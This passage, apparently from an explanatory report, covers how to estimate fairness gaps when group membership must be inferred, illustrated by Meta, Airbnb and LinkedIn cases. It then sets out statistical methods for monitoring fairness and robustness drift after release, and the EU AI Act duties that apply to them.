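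Errors in inferring group membership aren't random, and they can distort the measured gap. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each of two neighborhoods. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. If the lender approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one, it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An evaluator who knows only the addresses and uses a 50% cutoff would count everyone in the richer neighborhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B, and so would measure a gap of 100 points.

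Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B:

estimated selection rate for A = sum of (probability of A × decision) / sum of (probability of A)

Here a decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In the example, this correctly gives 70% for A and 30% for B.

An evaluator can also calculate bounds, the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. The bounds are valid if the group shares are right, regardless of how the lender treats neighbors from different groups. The table compares the methods for three lending policies, the first two from Chen and colleagues.

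| Lending policy | True gap | Cutoff | Weights | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 to 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighborhood, 20% and 30% in the poorer one | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Approves 90% of A and 70% of B in the richer neighborhood, 50% and 30% in the poorer one | 36 | 48 | 19 | −12 to 80 |

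Weights give the right answer only if the lender treats people with the same address alike, whatever their group. Under the third policy it favors A by 20 points in each neighborhood, and the weights miss this because they spread each neighborhood's approvals evenly over its residents. The error in A's selection rate is

−(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20) / 0.5 = −0.084

where 0.7 and 0.3 are the groups' shares of each neighborhood and 0.5 is A's share of all applicants. B's rate is too high by the same amount, so the estimated gap is about 17 points too small. Weights therefore understate a gap when people from the disadvantaged group do worse than their own neighbors, which is when an evaluator most needs to find it.

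Bounds avoid this assumption but can be too wide to be useful. They are narrow when each neighborhood consists almost entirely of one group, or when nearly everyone in it gets the same decision. A further assumption can also narrow them. If the evaluator is confident that B does no better than A in either neighborhood, the weighted estimate becomes the lower bound, and the third range narrows to 19 to 80.

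Chen and colleagues tested cutoffs and weights on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They estimated race from location alone, because the public data has no surnames. Cutoffs overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. Stricter cutoffs overstated the gaps even more. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who remained lived mostly in areas where their own group predominated and approval rates were lower.

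The true gap does not always lie between the two estimates. It did for these mortgages, but both methods overstate the gap under the second policy in the table.

### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it chose which Facebook users would see housing ads, and the two sides settled the same month. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

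Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race with BISG. For each ad, it compares the people who could have seen it with the people who did:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share of eligible views − group's share of actual views|

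Eligible views are all the ad views, for any advertiser, that users in the ad's target audience had in the past 30 days. If the variance is high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to bring the shares closer together. The settlement sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
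|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An ad can meet the 10% limit and still have a large disparity between groups. Suppose the eligible views are 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% White and 10% other, and the actual views are 12%, 13%, 65% and 10%. The variance is 10%. But Black users received 60% of the views they would have received in proportion to their eligible share, and White users received 118%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.51.

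Meta has met the targets by narrow margins. The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, reported that in one four-month period 81.3% of ads were within the 10% limit for estimated race and 58.8% were within the 5% limit. In another report, Guidehouse recalculated the percentages and found no difference from Meta's. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying data, because Guidehouse, which Meta pays with the department's consent, works from totals that Meta supplies. Guidehouse had to use synthetic data to check how much the BISG cutoffs matter.

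Imana and colleagues also criticize the settlement's metric. It counts views rather than people, so showing an ad five times to one Black user counts as much as showing it once to five. It gives an ad with a thousand views the same weight as one with a million. Meta can also meet the targets by showing an ad less often to the group that was ahead, which benefits nobody. When Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without Meta's system, the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost.

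The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest dated October 2024 and revised in December 2024.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb had a different problem because its hosts made the decisions. In a field experiment, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2015) found that hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than identical guests with distinctively White names.

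Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, launched in the US in 2020, measures perceived race, the race that other people would assume from a guest's first name and photo. For discrimination by hosts, this is arguably a more valid measure than self-reported race, because hosts react to what they see. Perceived race would be a poor measure of bias in a credit model that uses addresses but not photos.

Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, set out the procedure:

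1. Airbnb groups or removes booking records until several guests share every remaining combination of details, such as three acceptances and one refusal.
2. It sends names and photos to an outside partner in a form that Airbnb itself can't later decrypt.
3. The partner records the race it perceives and returns the labels without names, photos or account details.
4. Airbnb changes some labels so that guests with matching records don't all have the same perceived race. Otherwise, anyone who knew a guest's booking history could work out the label.
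5. Airbnb calculates the gap from the altered data.

In simulations, this protection raised the smallest change that Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20%. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a 20% increase takes about 44% more data.

The earliest published results used a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021, as Fortune (2022) reported. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with 2023. The last two rows here follow from its figures:

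| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Black guests' failure rate divided by White guests' | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap nearly halved in percentage points, but much of that drop came from bookings failing less often for everyone. Guests perceived as Black were still 37% more likely to have a booking fail. The impact ratio would have raised no concern in either year.

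Airbnb credits several changes, including reminders that made pending requests harder for hosts to overlook. It also let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a booking without the host's approval. The success rate includes these bookings, so it can improve even if hosts treat the requests they review as before. In September 2026, Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), the program's web page, still listed that report as the latest, so the newest public figures describe 2023.

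### LinkedIn's encrypted calculation

LinkedIn keeps the whole measurement inside the company but divides it between two teams. One team holds the estimates of race. The other runs the product being tested and holds its results. Osoba and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The first team randomly changes some of the survey answers, combines them with BISG probabilities and caps any probability close to certainty.
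2. Both teams encrypt their member IDs, each with its own key. An ID encrypted with both keys comes out the same in either order, so the teams can match records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts its results with a method that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers without decryption. The first team uses the probabilities as weights and adds up the encrypted results.
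4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and both teams delete the individual data.

The random changes in the first step protect people who answered the survey. With six categories, LinkedIn keeps a true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. If ε is 3, about 80% of answers stay the same and each wrong category has a 4% chance. Nobody can be sure that a particular record is true, but an analyst who knows these rates can still estimate a group's share of the answers.

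LinkedIn has used the method on two live ranking systems, which shows it is practical at a large company. Encryption protects the estimates but does not make them more accurate. Since the method relies on weights, it could understate a gap between members of different races who have similar surnames and live in the same place. Both teams work for the same employer, so members still have to trust the company's internal rules, such as minimum group sizes and legal approval for each measurement.

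### The privacy objection

People who face discrimination have the most to lose if someone misuses data about their race or disability. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset built to test fairness could later help someone discriminate, and that the risk grows as a company holds more data and keeps it longer. An incorrect estimate can also harm a person. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* adds that fixed categories can misrepresent people and make social divisions look natural.

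Without measurement, a company can't find a gap between groups or tell whether it has fixed it. Airbnb's experience supports this. The company used its measurements to choose changes, and the gap then shrank, although the figures can't show how much each change contributed.

This reply works only if someone acts on the result. A company that collects sensitive data, finds a gap and does nothing has exposed people to a risk for no benefit. EDF (2026), a briefing from the European Disability Forum, similarly objected that a proposed change to EU law made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on the developers and users of AI.

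### What EU law allows

That change took effect on July 27, 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

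The processing must be "strictly necessary", a tougher standard than the European Commission had proposed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Council and Parliament both insisted on it. An organization also has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
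- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The article explicitly creates no obligation for the newly included organizations to look for bias. The AI Act does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the same amendment postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. As of December 2026, the permission applies but the duty does not yet, although separate discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

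The conditions also affect which methods a European company can use. The ban on access by other parties could rule out sending special-category data to a trusted third party, while a calculation split between two teams in one company would comply more easily. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again to check whether the correction lasted.

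## How can fairness and robustness be monitored after release?

Suppose the lender tests its model in January and finds an acceptable gap in selection rates between groups. By July it has retrained the model and opened branches in another region. Overall accuracy, the figure managers watch, hasn't changed, but the gap has doubled. Narla describes a similar hypothetical case, in which no alert goes off because nobody measures the gap continuously. An audit assesses a system at one point in time, while monitoring repeats the measurement on the live system and adds a rule for when to raise an alert.

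Fairness can drift in real data. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, pneumonia and readmission after surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using about 1.7 million operations. Performance gaps by race and sex changed over time, both in the original models and in versions the researchers kept updating. Updating sometimes closed a gap that had opened and sometimes widened it.

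### The steps of a monitor

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. For the lender, they could look like this:

1. Define: the lender chooses a metric, such as demographic parity difference, along with the groups, the limit and the data to compare against.
2. Observe: software records each decision, the applicant's group and the version of the model.
3. Detect: every week, a program calculates the gap and applies the alert rule.
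4. Notify: the program sends any alert to a named person.
5. Analyze: that person works out whether the cause is chance, faulty data, different applicants, a new model or the loan officers.
6. Respond: the lender repairs the data, goes back to the previous model or has loan officers decide the affected cases.

In the first step, the lender will miss slow changes if it compares each week with the one before. A gap that grows by 0.005 a week never looks unusual, but after six months it has grown by 0.13. A fixed baseline, such as the results at release, would reveal this growth. But if different people apply for loans in December than in June, a fixed baseline from June can cause an alert every winter, so the lender may also need to compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

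### Measures available at once, and measures that have to wait

The lender can compute only the fairness metrics based on selection rates as soon as it makes its decisions. It has to wait for repayment records to compute error rates. It can also check applications the same day for missing values and changes in applicants' incomes.

To check inputs, a team can measure the distance between the test data and recent data. Suppose 30% of applicants in the test data had low incomes, 50% had middle incomes and 20% had high ones, and this month the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. Half the sum of the differences, the formula in Meta's housing settlement, gives

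½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10

A large distance is a warning that test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse. The model can also get worse while the distance stays small. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a recession makes people with the same incomes less likely to repay, the applications can look normal while the model's errors increase. Changes in inputs are among the properties teams monitor most, but only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues cover concept drift.

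Monitoring robustness requires checking both the model's inputs and its accuracy. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can check every day whether the images have become darker or come from a new scanner, but it needs doctors to label a random sample to learn whether the model still reads them correctly. If doctors check 200 scans a month and the model is right on 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 4 percentage points, so a drop of 2 points could go unnoticed for months. The hospital also has to report accuracy separately for each scanner, because good results on the old ones can hide poor results on the new one.

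Outcomes that take time to appear can mislead a team that uses them too soon. Suppose 10 of every 100 loans default, all within six months, and the other borrowers finish repaying after a year. At six months, every loan with a known outcome is a default. The lender can avoid this distortion by comparing loans of the same age, such as last year's loans with this year's, each 12 months after issue. This comparison is valid, but it describes decisions the lender made a year ago.

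Waiting doesn't help with refused applicants, whose outcomes the lender never sees. This can make a model look better as it gets worse. In the original example, the lender approved 170 of the 200 people in group B who would repay and 45 of the 300 who would default. If it raises the threshold and approves 140 and 20 instead, the share of approved loans that default, which is the only error rate the lender can calculate directly, falls from 21% to 12.5%. But the true positive rate also falls, from 85% to 70%.

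One remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Under the original threshold, the lender refuses 285 people in group B, of whom 30 would repay. If it lends to a random 10% of them, about three will repay. Each stands for ten people, so the lender estimates that it would normally refuse 30 people who would repay, and gets the correct true positive rate:

170 / (170 + 30) = 85%

This is expensive because the lender makes about 25 loans that default. It is also imprecise, because the estimate becomes 94% if the lender happens to get one person who repays instead of three, and 77% if it gets five. In welfare or policing, random checks on people the model did not flag would mean investigating people nobody suspects.

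Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the treatment prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. A monitor that counts such cases as errors would underestimate the model's accuracy.

When outcomes are unavailable, teams use proxies, such as scores from another model or changes in inputs. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking the proxies against expert judgments or delayed outcomes for a sample of cases. The sample has to include cases the monitor did not flag, because flagged cases alone can't show what the monitor misses.

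### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A check that works well once can be useless every week. In the earlier example with 40 qualified people in the smaller group, the measured gap in true positive rate exceeded 0.1 about 9% of the time, although the true gap was zero. If the lender runs this check on 52 independent weekly samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.91⁵² ≈ 99%

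The lender should expect four or five false alarms a year from one metric and one pair of groups. If it tracks three metrics for five pairs of groups, it runs 780 checks a year. Even if each check has only a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about eight false alarms a year.

The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the lender can allow each weekly check a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, which means raising an alert only if the measured gap exceeds about 0.19. But if the true positive rate in the smaller group really fell by 15 points, each check would have just a 30% chance or so of detecting it. A larger sample is the only way to reduce both false alarms and missed drops. With a fixed amount of data, the lender has to choose between more false alarms and slower detection, and monitoring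 designs differ mainly in how they balance the two.

### Separate windows with confidence intervals

Amazon's bias-checking tool, SageMaker Clarify, calculates a fairness metric on separate batches of live data. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example in which the tool checks every two days whether the difference in selection rates is between −0.1 and 0.1. Because a small batch can produce a large difference by chance, the tool uses the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

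Suppose the lender has 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B each week, and approves 57% and 43% of them. The true gap is 0.14, above the limit. In a typical week, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26. It overlaps the allowed range, so there is no alert.

In this example the true value is outside the allowed range, and the overlap shows only that the lender has too little data to be sure. AWS explains that the tool treats an overlap as a sign that the true value is likely to be within the range, which is too generous. A smaller batch widens the interval and makes it easier for an unfair model to pass.

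The design also does not use earlier results. Ten weeks like this one would probably produce about one alert. If the lender combined all ten weeks, the interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.18, just above the limit. A company that uses separate windows can therefore run a second check over a longer period, such as a quarter, to find smaller, lasting gaps.

Amazon closed Model Monitor, the part of SageMaker that runs these checks, to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests combining open-source monitoring tools with other Amazon services instead.

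### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the gap has exceeded a limit. Narla starts from the 0.1 convention and adds 0.01 of slack, so that tiny excesses don't count:

S = max(0, previous S + gap − 0.11)

The monitor raises an alert when S exceeds 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 a week:

| Week | Gap | S | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | No |
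| 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | No |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.09 | No |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Yes |

A gap of 0.25 would trigger an alert in the first week, and a gap of 0.12 in the eleventh. Weeks with small gaps reduce the total, but it can't fall below zero, so a long run of them doesn't delay a later alert.

The numbers 0.11 and 0.1 don't suit every sample size or number of groups. With ten groups of 100 qualified people each, the measured gap in true positive rate averages 0.11 even if the model treats everyone equally, as the table of average measured gaps showed. A cumulative sum of that gap would eventually raise an alert about a fair model. A team can avoid this by tracking specific pairs of groups or by subtracting the part of the gap that comes from sampling. The team can also run the monitor on past data first and count the false alarms.

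Narla tested the monitor only on simulated drift. For each of the 21 pairs of model and dataset, the simulation moved the gap 60% of the way from its corrected value back to its original value. Nine models triggered an alert within two steps of release because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. One of these gaps had fallen from 0.290 to 0.193, which an audit might have recorded as a success. Five more models, all using the same law school data, triggered an alert seven or eight steps into the drift. The remaining seven never triggered one, including a model whose gap rose from 0.010 to almost 0.13 but did not stay high for long enough.

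The size of each simulated change depended on how much the correction had helped, so the results show how the monitor reacts to a chosen pattern, but not how often real systems drift or how many false alarms a company would get.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst decides in advance how much data to collect. An analyst who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result will get too many false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that a team can check after every decision without raising the rate of false alarms.

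An imaginary gambler bets that the model is unfair, starting with a wealth of 1. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the gambler chooses a bet, λ, before seeing the decisions. The wealth then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If λ is 0.25, the wealth grows by 25% when the lender approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 25% when it approves only the applicant from B, and stays the same when both get the same decision. The method adjusts λ over time based on which group has been approved more often.

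If both groups have the same selection rate, the gambler can't expect to make money with any betting strategy. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the team raises an alert when the wealth reaches 20. This limit covers all the team's checks combined, however many it makes.

With selection rates of 57% and 43%, a gambler who always bet 0.25 would reach a wealth of 20 after about 155 pairs on average. But this version tests whether the gap is exactly zero, so with enough data it will also raise an alert over a gap too small to matter. A second version subtracts a tolerated gap from each difference. It must test both directions, so it runs two bets and raises an alert when either wealth reaches 40. With a tolerated gap of 0.1, a true gap of 0.14 takes about 2,300 pairs to detect, even with ideal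 bet sizes.

The next table compares the three designs for the lender with 200 applicants from A and 100 from B each week. The waits are approximate averages. Those for the test by Chugg and colleagues are based on 100 pairs a week and ideal bets, so a real test would take longer.

| True gap | Separate windows | Cumulative sum | Sequential test, tolerating 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (within the limit) | A false alarm every 40 weeks | A false alarm every 11 weeks | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one |
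| 0.14 | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 0.20 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The cumulative sum is fastest partly because these settings accept more false alarms. A higher alert level would produce fewer false alarms but make it slower. The cumulative sum is a good choice if an alert only means that an analyst looks at a chart, because false alarms then do little harm. The guarantee of the sequential test may justify slower detection if an alert stops the lender from using the model or a regulator will rely on it.

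Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with two ordinary methods on credit, census and insurance data. The first method tested each new batch without a correction, and its false alarm rate was far above the intended level. In the few cases where it found unfairness sooner than the betting test, it also raised false alarms more than half the time. The second method halved the permitted error for each new batch, which mostly fixed the false alarms but made it slow to detect unfairness. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed within the intended limit, and the test was almost always the fastest at a given rate of false alarms. It also performed best when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. These experiments used benchmark datasets and a planned change, not live systems. The betting test also doesn't guarantee an alert if a gap opens and then closes.

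The test can handle data that overrepresents some people. Each result counts in proportion to

person's share of the population / chance that the data includes them

This is the same principle as letting one randomly approved applicant stand for ten. It works only if everyone has some chance of being in the data, so it can't estimate outcomes for applicants the lender would normally refuse if the lender never approves any of them.

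An outside auditor may be able to check a system only by sending it test cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts sequential testing to this situation, with the goal of reaching a verdict in as few queries as possible. Some systems return a score as well as a decision, which gives the auditor more information per query. According to the paper, however, a test of scores isn't an exact test of the decisions people receive. Its experiments draw cases from a fixed pool, so they don't cover changes in who uses the system.

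### When the model keeps changing

Each time the lender retrains its model, it needs to know whether an earlier fairness result still applies. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates leave the gap in selection rates unchanged and how much data an auditor needs to identify those updates.

In one approach, the company gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the kinds of model it may switch to, such as a random forest. The auditor estimates the current model's fairness gap and then looks for models of the new kind with the same gap. A weak audit has to find only one such model, while a strong audit has to find all of them so that the company can choose freely among them.

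For a finite list of candidate models, the amount of data in a weak audit grows with

(1 / ε²) × log(8 × number of candidates / δ)

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data. Allowing a million candidates instead of a thousand takes only about 60% more if δ is 5%. For infinite families of models, what matters is how many different patterns of treatment across the two groups the family can produce. If there is no limit on this, no amount of data is enough.

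Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and student performance data, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 records, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data. Both errors are larger than 0.005, the tolerance they report staying below. The method also assumes that the company can say in advance what kind of model it will use and that the applicants stay the same. A lender that buys its model from a vendor may not know what kind of model it will get, and it can't be sure that its applicants will stay the same.

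A lender can get a more modest answer by keeping its old model and running both versions on the same recent applicants:

| Model | Applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Last year's | 0.06 |
| Old | This month's | 0.09 |
| New | This month's | 0.14 |

Here the change in applicants added 0.03 to the gap and the new model added 0.05, so going back to the old model would remove more than half of the increase. A company can't make this comparison when a provider has replaced a rented model, unless the company saved the old model's answers to a fixed set of test requests.

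The comparison also helps to find the cause of a fault, which is the challenge that Naveed and colleagues found most often, in 31 of 94 sources. None of the sources covers monitoring of the whole system, from data preparation to the application where people use the results. If an income feed starts to send monthly figures instead of yearly ones, monitoring only the decisions will reveal a new gap but not its cause. Retraining the model on the faulty data could then make the problem permanent.

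### How organizations monitor their systems

There is little evidence that monitoring works in practice. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in other controlled settings, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. Some vendors report thousands of customers or billions of monitored predictions, but those figures don't measure how many problems the tools found or how many alerts were false.

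In the review, 17 sources described tools or methods that address gaps in monitoring fairness and other social effects, while only four raised such gaps as a challenge. The review lists practitioners' failure to adopt these tools and methods as an open problem.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. About 77% said they monitored their live systems, mostly with automated tools. Only 34% answered an open question about difficulties. Their most common complaints were about extra work, including alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention because so many alerts are false. Difficulties with setup came next, especially choosing metrics and alert thresholds. One participant described struggling with "dealing with noisy alerts" while keeping dashboards useful. Another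 found it hard to ensure fairness across subgroups because some had too little data with known outcomes.

When participants chose what future tools should improve, fairness monitoring received 13% of the choices, compared with 19% for automatic setup and 18% for performance monitoring. These are shares of all choices rather than of participants, who could choose several options. Interest in monitoring fairness was greater than practice, since only a small portion of participants reported doing it.

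The survey can't show how common monitoring is across the industry, because the researchers recruited participants through social media, direct messages and a paid survey service, and 35% of the participants lived in Pakistan. Naveed and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production were not monitored. The two results may be compatible, because someone who monitors one important model and ignores five others would answer that they monitor their systems.

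A fast alert helps less if the response is slow. About 40% of participants said finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. If the lender makes 300 decisions a week, a gap that takes four weeks to detect and one more week to fix affects about 1,500 applicants. The lender can reduce the harm by deciding in advance what to do while it investigates, such as having loan officers review refusals. It can also reconsider the decisions it made before the alert.

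### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence later training. The article doesn't set a minimum score or name a robustness metric.

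Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after release and to check that the systems still comply with the Act. The technical documentation must include a written plan for this monitoring. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and to tell the provider about risks they find. Neither article specifies which fairness metric to track, how often to measure it or how large a gap should trigger an alert.

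The amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties along with the duty to look for bias, so for lenders they start in December 2027.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and later that year set a target of the end of 2026 for the main standards. A company that follows a finished standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act, but only after the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a company preparing for 2027 has to choose its own metrics, limits and alert rules and be ready to justify them.
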